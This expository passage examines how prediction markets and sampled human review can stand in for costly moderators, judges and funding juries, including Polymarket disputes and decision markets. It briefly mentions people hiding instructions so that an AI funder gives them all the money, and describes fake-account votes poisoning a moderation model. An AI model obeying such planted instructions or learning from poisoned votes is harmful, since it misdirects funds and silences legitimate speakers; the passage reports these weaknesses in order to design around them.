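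Multiplying gains and losses by 10,000 would restore the $2, but it would put $100,000 at risk on a $10 vote. Few people could cover that loss, and a bettor with logarithmic utility and $10,000 would cut the stake to about 20 cents. In the 2015 design, with 1% of comments reviewed, the same $10 bet earns 2 cents, and scaling would put only $1,000 at risk.

Refunds make manipulation cheap for the same reason. Suppose a spammer bets $1,000 on his own post, and other readers are certain that Doug would reject it. To hide the post, they must together bet more than $1,000. They expect to gain 10 cents but lose 22 cents in interest. The spammer's average loss on the bet is also 10 cents. Scaling gains and losses would raise it to $1,000, but he would have to prove that he could pay $10 million.

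### Who pays the bettors?

Buterin expected manipulators to supply the profit, since anyone who bets on a bad post offers money to those who bet against it. In the discussion below his post, he argued that manipulation would settle at a low level instead of disappearing. If it stopped, nobody would have a reason to bet against posts, and spam would become worthwhile again. But relying on manipulators doesn't make the profit any larger, because their stakes are also at risk only once in 10,000 posts.

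One reader asked why anyone would vote for obvious spam. If nobody did, a vote against it would earn nothing, and nobody would invest in software to find it. Buterin replied that spammers would vote for their own posts to keep them visible for longer. The reader also suggested that a spammer could use a second account to bet against his own post, profiting from its victims if the post survived and from the bet if it didn't. Buterin answered that such a bet pays only if other people support the post. He ruled out funding the markets in advance, the usual remedy for too few traders, because spammers could then post junk, bet against it and collect the subsidy.

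Doug is also a danger because he can bet on his own verdicts. If he knows which post he will judge, he can win the full stake while everyone else faces odds of one in 10,000. This is another reason to hold the draw after betting closes. Buterin wanted Doug to be a "decentralised autonomous organisation", or DAO, whose members vote through a blockchain. The public could then be more confident that the moderators weren't secretly coordinating their verdicts and bets. A DAO is slow, but it would rarely have to decide anything.

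Another reader proposed a game like poker, in which anyone can reverse the current verdict on a post by depositing twice as much as the previous player. The side that stops first loses its money to the other. Doug steps in only if the deposit passes 1,000 tokens, and he takes his fee from it. The next comment compared this game to Hanson's double-or-nothing lawsuits, although those use a coin toss, rather than the players' willingness to pay, to decide whether the stakes double.

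### Trials on forums

One developer in the 2018 discussion tested the scheme on r/ethtrader, a Reddit forum for Ethereum traders. When the market turned against a post, a one-hour countdown began, after which the post disappeared. It could return only if the market turned back in its favour.

The developer expected most bets against posts to go uncontested because they would target spam, yet each would cost a transaction fee. A common fund might compensate the people who placed them. Buterin suggested that people instead sign 50-cent bets without recording them on the blockchain, so that a fee would be due only when somebody took the other side. The developer gave no figures on accuracy or participation, and there seem to be no published results of the trial.

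Other builders in the discussion kept prediction but dropped the random review. A site called Relevant compared users' predictions with votes weighted by reputation, while a company called Proof paid voters in the majority from the minority's stakes. In another prototype, the market's result stood unless somebody challenged it with a larger stake, and the moderator decided only after several challenges. Writing Monks, a tool that lets a group share a Twitter account, asked members to bet on how many likes a post would get. These designs don't make bettors wait for a rare random review, but votes and likes may reward popularity where a careful moderator would not.

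### Predicting the moderator with a model

The AI researcher Paul Christiano suggested a way to save moderators' time without betting. *Crowdsourcing moderation without sacrificing quality* (Christiano 2016) describes a system called virtual moderation, in which a trusted moderator judges a limited number of comments. A machine-learning model learns from these verdicts to predict, mainly from readers' votes, how the moderator would judge the rest.

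Since nobody is paid, rare reviews don't weaken anyone's reward. The verdicts serve as training data, so their number matters more than the fraction of posts they cover. On a forum with 10,000 posts a day, a moderator who judged one post in 10,000 would need more than three months to provide 100 examples.

The model can be manipulated because votes are free. An attacker could write many comments that the moderator is sure to hide and have fake accounts vote on them in a fixed pattern. The model would learn to associate that pattern with hidden comments, and the attacker could then suppress any comment he disliked by having the accounts vote on it in the same way.

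Dai's *Combining Prediction Technologies to Help Moderate Discussions* (2016) combines Christiano's proposal with Buterin's. Readers can vote and bet, and the model sets the opening odds. People then need to bet only where they think the model is wrong, so the forum can pay less to attract them. Moderators review the comments with the most disagreement, whether between the model and the bettors or among the bettors. Commenters must also bet on their own comments, which would make the fake-account attack more expensive.

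Christiano, replying to Dai, thought the model needed no special role, since an algorithm can place bets just as people can. Most readers would never see the market, and a few gamblers would run programs that turned readers' votes into bets. Moderators would still have to give some verdicts, he thought, because bettors need examples of the moderators' taste and because money has to pass from bad predictors to good ones. He would review a comment when the bettors' disagreement was large enough to pay for the moderator's time.

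Several readers were sceptical. One had moderated forums and said most attackers weren't sophisticated enough to justify the added complexity. Christiano shared that impression for the time being, but he expected AI to make sophisticated manipulation easier. Another reader predicted that compulsory deposits would drive away most contributors. A third worried about people who could profit from influencing the moderators, and Christiano conceded that this was harder to deal with.

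### Standing in for an expensive judge

In *From prediction markets to info finance* (November 2024), Buterin extended the idea from forum moderation to any trusted procedure that is slow and expensive. He credits the proposal to Hanson. A market predicts what the procedure would decide, and the organiser runs the procedure in perhaps 0.01% of cases, chosen at random, by trading volume or by a mixture of the two. Buterin calls the result "distilled" human judgment. In the other cases, the organiser could reverse the trades, pay everyone nothing, or round the market's price to 0 or 1 and treat that as the verdict.

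These options create different incentives. Reversing the trades is the refund rule of 2018. Paying everyone nothing would be Hanson's gambled-asset rule if winning shares in reviewed markets paid about 10,000 times the ordinary amount, but the essay doesn't specify a multiplier. Settling by the market price keeps payoffs at full size but rewards traders for predicting one another. A trader who is sure the judge would say no should still bet on yes if she expects the price to end above one half, because the judge will overrule the market at most once in 10,000 cases.

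Buterin would subsidise the markets with small sums, and he expects cheap AI traders to make even a $10 market informative. But under the refund rule, the organiser also gets the subsidy back in 9,999 cases out of 10,000, so a $10 subsidy is worth at most a tenth of a cent to the traders on average. A subsidy of $100,000 per market would be worth $10, but traders would need large stakes of their own to win it.

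Kleros, a company that settles disputes through a blockchain, tried a much less extreme version with real money. In the trial, described in Kleros' *What the First Foresight Experiment Taught Us About Predicting Clément's Movie Taste* (2026), 113 people predicted how Clément Lesaege, the company's chief technology officer, would rate 16 films relative to the other films he had rated. He watched five of them: the three with the highest predictions, one he picked himself and one chosen at random. According to Kleros' *16 Movies, 1 Judge, and a Prediction Market*, bets on the other 11 ended without profit or loss.

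The market's predictions missed Lesaege's ratings by an average of 32 percentile points. Estimates from the rating site Criticker missed by 38, and ChatGPT missed by 42 when it had only public information. Lesaege's own ChatGPT account, which had a memory of his preferences, missed by 19. The market was closer than Criticker on only three of the five films, though Kleros describes its lead as a real signal. A guess of 50 for every film would have missed by about 22 points, less than either the market or Criticker.

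The choice of films may explain part of the market's error. Films with the highest predictions are more likely than most to be overrated, and the market overrated the top three by 37 to 47 points. It was off by 17 points on the randomly chosen film. The trial also reviewed nearly a third of the films, so it is a poor guide to markets in which a bettor has one chance in 10,000 of being paid.

### Dividing money among software projects

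Buterin's largest application of the idea is to public funding. Ethereum relies on free software that in turn relies on other free software, and no donor can judge every dependency. In Deep Funding, AI models propose how much credit each project deserves, and human jurors check a sample of the proposals. The models that best match the jurors' judgments then determine how donations are divided. Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, reports that Buterin provided the first $250,000. Of this, $170,000 was for the software projects, $40,000 for the model that agreed best with the jurors, and $40,000 for the best submissions with public code.

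According to ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025), Buterin expects that if a single AI system were in charge of funding, people would hide instructions wherever they could, telling it to give them all the money. He prefers an open market of models with human checks.

In *Deep Funding*, by Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta, every project has a weight (its share of the credit for Ethereum) and an originality score (the share of that credit it keeps for its own work). A project with a weight of 10% and an originality score of 0.8 would receive $100 of a $1,000 donation, keep $80 and pass $20 to the software it depends on. The Brave web browser might score only 0.2, because it builds on an existing browser, Chromium.

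Jurors see two projects, choose the more valuable one and say how many times more valuable it is. A formula then finds the set of weights that best fits all the comparisons, so jurors don't have to name percentages.

### A contest prize is not a scaled payoff

The first rounds of Deep Funding were contests with prizes for the most accurate models. The sponsor pays the same $40,000 whether the jurors check 5% of the claims or all of them, so the prize doesn't need a multiplier to make up for rare reviews. Multiplying every model's score by the same number would also leave the ranking unchanged. The sponsor knows the cost in advance, and the contestants can't go into debt.

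The drawback is that contestants are paid for beating one another, so they may gain by misreporting their beliefs. Suppose ten contestants all think a claim is 70% likely to be true, and the jurors check only that claim. If everyone reports 70%, each gets a tenth of the prize. If only one reports 100%, that contestant wins the whole prize if the claim is true, for an expected 70% of it. Under a scaled proper score, the same exaggeration would reduce the expected payment. Real contests can be this small. A related challenge to forecast $1.5 million in grants had 11 competing models, according to Live Bitcoin News' *Vitalik Backs Gitcoin Deep Funding After GG23 Challenge Win*. Checking more claims makes exaggeration less attractive because luck then has less influence on who wins.

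Contestants can also enter more than once. In the example, someone who submitted one model at 100% and another at 0% would be certain to win if everyone else reported 70%. Yeung and colleagues cite multiple entries as one reason to replace the contest with a market, where opposite bets cancel out. A market also lets traders bet only on the projects they know, while contestants had to give a weight for every project. Contests continued for a while, though. *Gitcoin OSS Domain* describes a $25,000 contest on 45 projects that ran alongside a market.

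### Scaled payoffs in the new market

In the market on originality scores, Yeung and colleagues do use a form of inverse-probability scaling, although they don't call it that. Suppose there are 100 projects and the jurors will score five of them, chosen at random. A trader pays $1 for a set of 100 tokens, one for each project. The five tokens for the scored projects pay 20 cents each, and the other 95 pay nothing. The complete set always returns $1, so its owner bears no risk from the draw.

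Traders can split each token into an "up" part and a "down" part. If the jurors give a project an originality score of 0.8, its up part pays 16 of the 20 cents and its down part pays the other 4. Suppose a trader expects a score of 0.8, but the market values the up part at 0.6 of a token. If she owns 100 sets, she can exchange her 100 tokens on this project for about 167 up parts. These will pay $26.67 instead of $20 if the jurors score the project and she is right. Since the chance that they score it is 5%, her expected gain is 33 cents, the same as from a $1 bet if the jurors scored every project.

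Hanson's audit lottery needed an outside party to supply the winnings. Here they come from the tokens on projects that the jurors don't score, much as Abramowicz's fixed fund pays for the few claims that his judges examine. This suits an AI model that has an opinion on every project and can use the whole set, but a specialist who knows only one project must tie up $100 to get the effect of a $1 bet under full review.

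The calculation assumes jurors choose projects at random. But Yeung and colleagues also want jurors to examine projects with volatile prices or signs of manipulation, and they would let anyone pay for an evaluation. Traders would then predict the score a project would receive if it were evaluated for one of these reasons, which may differ from its score in a random check.

The main market, on the projects' weights, has no multiplier because its tokens pay out for every project. It was the basis of a $350,000 round covering 98 software repositories. *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round* explains that model builders gain if their trades move prices closer to the evaluators' data and lose if they move them further away. Gitcoin divides the money according to the market's weights, but an evaluator's judgment may override them if the market is volatile or the organisers suspect manipulation.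 A committee also awards $10,000 for the best written explanations of the models, according to *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, so part of the reward doesn't depend on how accurate the predictions are.

Sampling adds noise to this market's settlement instead of making settlement rare. The 98 repositories form 4,753 possible pairs, and Gitcoin reports about 500 evaluations from 50 evaluators, which could cover at most about a tenth of the pairs.

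### How reliable were the jurors?

*Lessons from Building Verdict*, by the developer of the round's jury software, reports that 45 jurors made about 650 comparisons over roughly nine months in the trial run. Jurors disagreed 40% of the time about which of two projects was more valuable. If every comparison were equally contentious, even a model that always predicted the majority view would match an individual juror only about 72% of the time.

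The jurors also exaggerated differences. Their median answer rated one project five times as valuable as the other, while the weights that best fitted all their answers gave a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as a tool called Remix. After the formula combined this answer with the others, Solidity received about 25% of the funding. The software didn't show jurors the effect of their answers, so nobody knows whether the juror intended this.

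Jurors liked the AI-written project summaries in the new software, Verdict. But after about three months, only around 20 people had completed the process, even though Buterin had publicized it. Most of the data came from people the organisers had contacted personally. The developer concluded that the main obstacle was lack of motivation.

The software's AI suggestions may also have influenced the verdicts they were meant to inform. Verdict showed jurors which project an AI model preferred and by how much. The developer had instructed that model to disagree less than 10% of the time with a set of weights that another participant had calculated. Maintainers saw a table of AI-generated weights for the software that each project depends on, and corrected the entries they disagreed with, typically four to seven of them. A contestant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* used a published set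 of starting weights as the strongest evidence for his predictions, because he thought most jurors probably change only a few values. If he is right, a model can score well by copying the suggestions, and its accuracy is weak evidence about the value of the software being judged.

To find more jurors, the developer of Verdict recommends funding a project only if someone associated with it completes an evaluation. These people would know their own software well but would also have a financial interest in the verdict.

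## Reviewing only disputed claims

A random draw mostly picks claims that nobody doubts, so a reviewer learns little from checking them. The main alternative is dispute-triggered review, in which a reviewer judges a claim only if somebody challenges or bets against it. Courts, for example, hear a case only when somebody brings one.

### Betting on what a judge would conclude

In 2014, Christiano described a version for settling arguments, which he republished as *Of arguments and wagers* (2020). He hoped that it would eventually help people delegate decisions to very intelligent machines, but his example involves three people. Alice argues that a higher minimum wage would reduce poverty at a reasonable cost, Bob argues that it wouldn't, and both want to convince Judy. Judy could reach a sound conclusion with enough study, but she doesn't have the time. So she asks each to bet $100 that she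 would agree with them after hearing both sides. If either refuses, she can treat the argument as settled.

If both accept, Judy can ask for worse odds. Suppose Alice and Bob are each willing to risk $2 to win $1. That makes sense only for someone with at least a two-thirds chance of winning, and they can't both have that. Judy takes the other side of both bets, collects $2 from the loser and pays the winner $1. She keeps $1 whatever she decides, so the bets give her no reason to favour either side. If hearing the argument takes time worth $60, she asks each of them to risk $120 to win $60, which pays for her time.

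Judy starts with small stakes and raises them until either Alice and Bob settle on nearly the same odds or the gap between their odds becomes profitable enough to pay for a hearing. If they nearly agree, she adopts that probability without a hearing. Small bets alone wouldn't tell her much, because an advocate would gladly lose a few cents for a chance to persuade her.

Since Judy keeps the gap, Alice and Bob would both gain by narrowing it. They might do more research, consult an expert, or pay Judy for her opinion on one key point. Hanson's lottery lawsuits rely on a similar pressure to settle, but Christiano's scheme needs no multiplier because the people who disagree pay for the review.

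### Attention points

Some arguments are too long for Judy to hear at all, so Christiano also allows bets on parts of a claim. Suppose Alice and Bob are experts on how many trees there are in North America, and Bob wants to mislead Judy. They first give separate figures for Canada, the United States and Mexico. If they disagree about the United States, they divide it at the Mississippi, and they keep dividing until they disagree about a single hill, where Judy can easily find out who is right. Bob can foresee this, so he shouldn't be willing to bet much on his false total.

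For long arguments, Christiano replaces money with attention points, each worth perhaps one minute of Judy's time. Judy hands out one point for each minute she is willing to spend on the whole question. She hears a dispute only if her profit in points covers the minutes it will take. Anyone who runs out of points can't make any more claims.

Christiano suggests that if there are N similar claims, the stake on each should be at most about 1/√N of the total pool. If Judy has 600 minutes for an argument with 100 claims, each stake should be at most 60 points. The stakes can then add up to 6,000 points, ten times the number of minutes she has.

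The square root appears because the combined result of N independent even-money bets has a standard deviation of √N times one stake. With 100 bets of 60 points, the standard deviation is 600 points, which is the entire pool. Bad luck could therefore still bankrupt an honest arguer at Christiano's upper limit, and much smaller stakes would be safer.

One reader objected that the odds would depend on who was richer and could tolerate more risk. Christiano replied that the scheme works if one side can risk an amount equal to the value of Judy's time. If the people who hold a view can't afford that even together, Judy has to risk her own time by giving them points. The stakes in the example are higher than that, though, because Alice and Bob must each risk $120 to buy a $60 hearing. If each thought their chance of winning was only 60%, each would have to stake $180.

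The same reader worried that on any question with more than two answers, Alice and Bob could mislead Judy together. Christiano accepted that the scheme works only if one of the experts argues for the truth. With many possible answers, an expert is less likely to favour the right one by chance, so he relies on some experts defending it because it is true.

Another reader said he wouldn't offer odds of 80 to 1 on something he was 99% sure of, because an opponent's willingness to bet would suggest he had made a mistake. Such caution narrows the gap between the two sides' odds, so fewer disputes would cover the cost of a hearing.

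### How Polymarket settles its markets

Polymarket uses dispute-triggered review on a large scale through UMA (Universal Market Access), a blockchain protocol. Somebody proposes a result and deposits a bond, typically $750. Others can challenge the proposal by depositing an equal bond. If nobody does so during the challenge period, which lasts between two hours and two days, the result stands.

A first challenge usually cancels the proposal and restarts the process. If somebody also challenges the next proposal, the question can go to a vote among holders of UMA's digital tokens, who submit sealed votes and reveal them later. According to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a vote takes two to four days, and those who vote incorrectly lose some of their deposited tokens.

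Votes are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the history of Polymarket's questions from public blockchain records and counted 1,604 challenges to 159,447 proposals, or about 1%. Many questions that reach a vote aren't difficult. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* reports that in 1,792 of 3,323 votes, or 54%, the voters decided only that somebody had proposed a result too early.

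UMA treats whichever answer wins the vote as correct, so voters have reason to predict the majority. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralized prediction markets, compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people win by choosing the face they expect most others to choose. The truth is usually the easiest answer for voters to agree on, but they may be afraid to vote for it if a large token holder openly backs another answer.

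### The Ukraine mineral-deal market

In March 2025, people traded about $7 million on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April. CoinDesk (2025) reported that the price of "yes" rose from 9% to 100% between 24 and 25 March, although the two countries had not reached a deal. Somebody had proposed "yes" as the outcome, others had challenged it, and the token holders upheld it. Polymarket acknowledged that the market had settled too soon but gave no refunds, according to Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Polymarket suffers governance attack as whale manipulates Ukraine bet resolution; refuses refunds*.

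Accounts of the vote differ. ForkLog relayed a claim by the journalist Colin Wu that one person had cast 5 million tokens, a quarter of all votes, through three accounts and had profited from the result. CoinDesk's *Uma Protocol* instead named an account with just over 1.3 million tokens and added that nobody seemed to have made much money. UMA's supporters denied there had been an attack, according to a copy of CoinDesk's report posted on cryptonewz (2025).

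Even a quarter of the votes could not have decided the result, which needs 65%. Many other voters must also have chosen "yes", either because they believed it or because they expected it to win. The case is therefore better evidence that voters can agree on a wrong answer than that somebody bought the result.

Later disputes involved more money and were often about the meaning of a word. People traded over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, according to Wen, Zhou and Huang's *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026). He wore a dark jacket and trousers to a NATO summit, and the voters decided this wasn't a suit. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace with Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement could count as "permanent", as Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*. *Prediction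 markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) describes a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process is open to manipulation. Polymarket plans to use new contracts for new markets from November 2026, and these can take results from other sources as well as UMA, according to The Block's *Polymarket rolls out V2 upgrade with single ERC-1155 positions contract, pUSD collateral* (2026).

### Making a false verdict unprofitable

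*The Oracle Is Not Enough* proposes that, for voting to be safe, the deposits an attacker must control and risk losing to decide a vote should be worth at least as much as the attacker could gain from a false result. If 65% of the votes decide the result and the possible gain is $1 million, voters must deposit at least $1 million/0.65, or about $1.54 million, in total.

UMA doesn't enforce this condition. It relies partly on the fear that a corrupt vote would reduce the value of everybody's tokens. But if the price fell by 5%, someone with $2 million in tokens would lose only $100,000, however much they had won on the market. *SoK* points out that the lower price would also make the next attack cheaper.

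In the proposed design, voters choose how much to deposit on each challenged market, and a vote goes ahead only if the deposits are large enough. The same money can back several markets, but it must cover the combined gain from corrupting them. The deposits stay locked for a while after the market pays out, and during that time anyone who thinks the result was wrong can post a bond and appeal to a trusted authority. The authority confiscates the deposits of those who voted for the wrong result and uses them to compensate users, but it doesn't reverse the payout.

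The researchers tested the design in a simulation based on 3,029 past Polymarket challenges, using the value of open positions as a measure of the possible gain. In 24 markets, UMA's voters combined had too little at stake to meet the condition. For the others, the researchers calculated how much the organiser would have to pay voters to check the evidence. They assumed checking cost each voter an average of $0.20 with help from AI, $1 for a brief human check, or $4 for a longer one. Total rewards of about $20, $120 and $480 respectively were enough in 99% of the markets. A single forfeited $750 bond would cover any of these amounts.

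The rewards are low partly because one or a few wealthy voters can often supply the whole deposit. The result then depends on their fear of losing it rather than on many independent opinions. The model also assumes that voters who check the evidence always find the right answer, that somebody appeals every false result, and that the authority never makes a mistake. It excludes questions with no clear answer, so it is of little use for disputes like the one over the suit.

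### Bribing the reviewer after a random draw

By the same condition, scaling the payoffs makes random review more vulnerable to bribery. Suppose people hold $10,000 of open positions on each claim. Under full review, a false verdict can shift at most $10,000. If the organiser reviews one claim in a hundred and scales the payoffs, the positions on a claim drawn for review are worth $1 million, so a bettor can profitably offer a bribe a hundred times as large. A token vote on the claim would need about $1.54 million in deposits instead of $15,400. Under the refund rule, the gain from a false verdict would stay at $10,000.

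Across many claims, the same total amount depends on the reviewer under random review as under full review. If 100 claims are all reviewed, $10,000 depends on each verdict, while under random review $1 million depends on an average of one verdict. But one lie is easier to hide than 100. Suppose each false verdict has a 20% chance of being exposed, which would cost the reviewer $200,000 in future fees. A lie then costs the reviewer $40,000 on average. A bribe of up to $10,000 wouldn't cover that, but one of up to $1 million could.

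Holding the draw late helps a little, because a bribe paid before it has only a 1% chance of mattering. But a bettor can still promise the reviewer a share of the winnings if the claim is drawn. The organiser can make this harder by choosing the reviewer after betting closes. *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets* (Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock, 2016) recommends this timing because manipulators then can't target a market they know they will judge. The organiser can also keep the draw and the reviewer's name secret until the verdict. But the reviewer will know how much the verdict is worth and could look for a bettor who wants to buy it.

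Hiding the drawn claim among decoys doesn't reduce the average gain from a bribe if the number of reviews stays the same. Suppose the reviewer judges ten claims and a second draw decides which one counts. The payoffs on that claim must then be scaled up by another factor of ten, so each verdict has a one-in-ten chance of being worth $10 million, which still averages $1 million.

Larger panels reduce each member's influence, but they use up the savings from reviewing fewer claims. Freeman and colleagues set the value of a share to the fraction of the panel that says "yes", so one of m members can change the value of a $1 share by at most $1/m. With 100 members, each could shift $10,000 on the $1 million claim, as much as a lone reviewer could under full review. But having 100 people judge one claim in 100 costs as much as having one person judge every claim.

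A smaller panel is enough if exposure would be costly for its members. If a lie costs each member $40,000 on average, as in the earlier example, a panel of 26 makes bribery unprofitable, because each vote then shifts only about $38,500. Under majority rule, the panel would need 51 members, so that the briber would have to buy 26 votes for a total of $1.04 million.

### What each method misses

Reviewing only disputed claims fails when nobody who knows the truth objects. One reader of Dai's proposal for forum moderation pointed out that using disagreement to choose posts for review assumes many people have seen them. On Polymarket, someone who would lose $50 from a false result may not want to risk a $750 bond to challenge it. A cheat might also pay the only person who noticed to keep quiet.

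Looking for errors costs money too, so people with no bet to protect have less reason to do it when errors are rare. Suppose it costs $1 to check a proposal, and a successful challenger wins the other side's $750 bond. If fewer than one proposal in 750 is false, these people lose money on average by checking.

A random draw doesn't depend on anyone noticing an error, and it can be used to estimate how many errors go unchallenged. Polymarket's 1% challenge rate doesn't show how many of the other results were wrong. If a reviewer checked 300 unchallenged results at random and found no errors, Polymarket could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all unchallenged results were wrong.

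Reviewing claims at random is a poor way to find individual errors. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 claims are false, and people challenge 80 of these along with 20 true claims. Reviewing the 100 challenged claims finds 80 errors, while reviewing 100 claims at random finds one on average.

### Combining disputes with random draws

An organiser could review every challenged claim and a random sample of the rest. In the example, 100 extra reviews would give each of the 9,900 unchallenged claims a 1 in 99 chance of review. These reviews would find an average of only 0.2 of the remaining 20 errors, so nearly all of their value comes from deterrence. Reviewing only disputed claims would not deter someone who can gain $10 from a false claim that nobody will challenge. With the extra reviews, a $990 fine would cost him $10 on average and cancel the gain, if he could pay it.

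The organiser should scale up only the payoffs on unchallenged claims, because challenged ones are certain to be reviewed. The average payoff on a claim is then the same whether or not anyone challenges it. An honest author who dislikes the gamble can therefore invite a challenge and receive the ordinary reward for certain. A cheat might also invite a challenge, preferring a certain $10 fine to a small chance of a $990 one. If challenges were free, the organiser could end up reviewing almost everything, so the challenger or the losing side should pay for the review.

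Combining the methods also makes bribery harder. The most disputed claims would settle at ordinary stakes, and the multiplied stakes would apply only to unchallenged claims. Most of these would be easy to judge, so people would notice a false verdict. The losers would have good reason to appeal, and the organiser would need a large panel only for appeals. The main exceptions are obscure claims, where few people could recognise a false verdict.

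AI could make challenges cheaper. Wen and colleagues asked five language models to settle 259 disputed Polymarket questions using only information from before the final decision. The best model agreed with the final result in 89.6% of cases. Its accuracy could be different, since a model that wrongly said Ukraine had agreed to the mineral deal would also have matched UMA's result.

The models were much worse at predicting disputes from a market's rules. The best of the four that Wen and colleagues tested was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An organiser therefore couldn't have relied on them to choose claims for review in advance. A model could instead check each result once the evidence is available. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) proposes a related arrangement in which a language model checks the evidence that traders submit, and anyone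 who disagrees can stake money on a dispute. The organiser could then use random reviews to look for errors that both the model and the traders had missed.

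## Decision markets, where forecasts affect what gets settled

An organiser who wants to focus review on the most doubtful answers could ask each answerer how likely their answer is to be wrong, then check the doubtful ones more often. But this gives an answerer who wants to avoid a check a reason to overstate their confidence. The theory of this problem comes from decision markets, in which forecasts influence which forecasts get settled.

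Hanson proposed decision markets in 1999. Suppose a project manager will hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish on time. She opens a market for each developer, in which traders forecast whether that developer would finish on time if hired. She hires the developer with the higher forecast. Nobody will know how the other one would have done, so she cancels that market without paying anyone.

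### Profiting from the wrong choice

In 2010, Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed that traders in such a market can gain by steering the decision. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with the two developers. The current forecasts are 60% for A and 80% for B, and the last trader believes the true figure for A is 70% but agrees with the forecast for B. The market pays each trader the score of his own forecast minus the score of the one it replaces, so he earns money only by improving on earlier forecasts.

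If he honestly raises A to 70%, the manager still hires B and he earns nothing. If he also lowers B to 65%, she hires A, the developer he thinks is worse. His correction to A's forecast then earns him 0.01 on average under the quadratic score, and he loses nothing for lying about B because she cancels that market.

The problem is more serious when a trader has bad news. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of an energy company choosing between solar and wind. The market gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind two-fifths, but one trader believes that solar's chance is only one-third. If he reports this honestly, the company invests in wind and he earns nothing, because his warning about solar pays only if the company invests in solar. If he also claims that wind is certain to lose money, the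 company invests in solar and he expects to profit.

Othman and Sandholm proved that no ordinary scoring rule can fix this for a market if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast.

### Dividing by the probability of the action

Chen and colleagues solve this by choosing the action at random and scaling the payoffs. The manager can still favour the better developer, for example by hiring B with 98% probability and A with 2%. She then divides the traders' scores by the probability she had given to the developer she hired. A decision rule has full support if it gives every action a positive probability, whatever the forecasts.

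As with random review, the scaling cancels the probabilities, even when they depend on the final forecasts. A trader therefore expects the same total as if the manager took every action and settled every forecast at its ordinary score. He can't raise that total by steering her choice, and under a strictly proper score only an honest forecast maximizes it. In the example, the trader earns 0.01 on average by correcting A's forecast, however likely the manager is to hire A. He now loses 0.0225 on average by lowering B to 65%.

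The manager's decision rule must also have full support, meaning that every action has some chance of being taken, just as every claim needs some chance of review. This is necessary because traders who disagree only about an action that the manager will never take have no reason to report differently.

A market can make honesty the only best report if and only if its decision rule has full support. Full support guarantees that a suitable scoring rule exists, but an ordinary, unscaled one may still fail. One method that always works is to divide a strictly proper score by the probability of the action. In their 2014 paper, Chen and colleagues proved that every suitable rule has a similar form, with one payment that depends only on the forecast plus another that depends on the outcome and is divided by the probability of the action. If honesty only has to be one of several equally good reports,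 full support is unnecessary, since a flat fee for everyone achieves that.

The theorem assumes that traders maximize the expected payment for their current forecast alone and don't care which action the organiser takes. A trader who can trade twice might first mislead the others and then profit from correcting them, as in ordinary prediction markets. Chen and colleagues show that existing results on how prediction markets combine information also hold for decision markets when traders' information about one action has no bearing on the other actions. They left the more realistic case, in which the same information bears on several actions, as an open question.

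Since traders don't need to know the probabilities, the organiser can choose them after reading the forecasts, as long as traders trust her to keep them all above zero. Someone organising reviews could likewise read all the answers before deciding how likely each is to be checked.

### When an answerer's report sets the chance of review

Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Suppose an exam has three questions worth 10 points each, and she marks the first with 80% probability and each of the others with 10% probability. Students would do best to concentrate on the first. If she multiplies the score by 1.25 when she marks the first question and by 10 when she marks either of the others, each question is again worth up to 10 points on average.

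Now suppose the organiser reviews each answer with a probability equal to the answerer's reported chance of a fault, but never less than 1%. One answerer believes there is a 30% chance that his answer is faulty. If it is reviewed, his penalty is the squared difference between his report and the verdict, where a verdict of faulty counts as 1 and a verdict of sound counts as 0.

If he honestly reports 30%, his average penalty in a review is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3², or 0.21. He has a 30% chance of being reviewed, so his expected penalty is 0.063. If he reports zero, his penalty is 1 when a review finds a fault, but his chance of being reviewed is only 1%, so his expected penalty is 0.01 × 0.3, or 0.003. Dividing each penalty by the probability of review makes the honest report better, with an expected penalty of 0.21 against 0.3 for reporting zero.

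| Reported chance of a fault | Probability of review | Expected penalty, unscaled | Expected penalty, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (honest) | 30% | 0.063 | 0.21 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.0029 | 0.29 |
| 0% | 1% | 0.0030 | 0.30 |

Without scaling, his best report is 1%, the highest that still attracts the minimum level of review. With scaling, it is 30%.

Full support here requires only that every answer have some chance of review. The organiser can review some answers with certainty, because skipping a review reveals nothing about the answer, so there is no forecast about skipping to settle.

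An organiser could in principle exempt answerers who report exactly zero from the 1% minimum. Chen and colleagues found a slightly weaker condition for a single expert whose own report sets the probabilities. A few isolated reports can rule out an action, provided there are reports arbitrarily close to them that don't.

Under such an exemption, everyone who reported zero would receive the same payment, whether their answer was right or wrong. To stop answerers with doubts from reporting zero, the organiser would have to pay them more on average for admitting their doubts. Answerers would then earn least on the answers they were sure were right, and might prefer to write worse answers. A minimum review probability avoids this.

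Scaling doesn't cancel an answerer's other reasons for avoiding review, which might delay his work or embarrass him. If avoiding review is worth 0.2 to the answerer in the table, his best report under scaled penalties falls from 30% to 20%. The organiser could correct this by paying 0.2 to everyone who is reviewed. Craig Boutilier proposed such compensation for experts who care about a decision, but the organiser must know how much the expert stands to lose.

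### Large payments and deliberately worse choices

The smaller an action's probability, the more the organiser may have to pay if she takes it. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest probability her budget allows by dividing the largest unscaled payment for that action by the budget. She can then give the remaining probability to the action she prefers.

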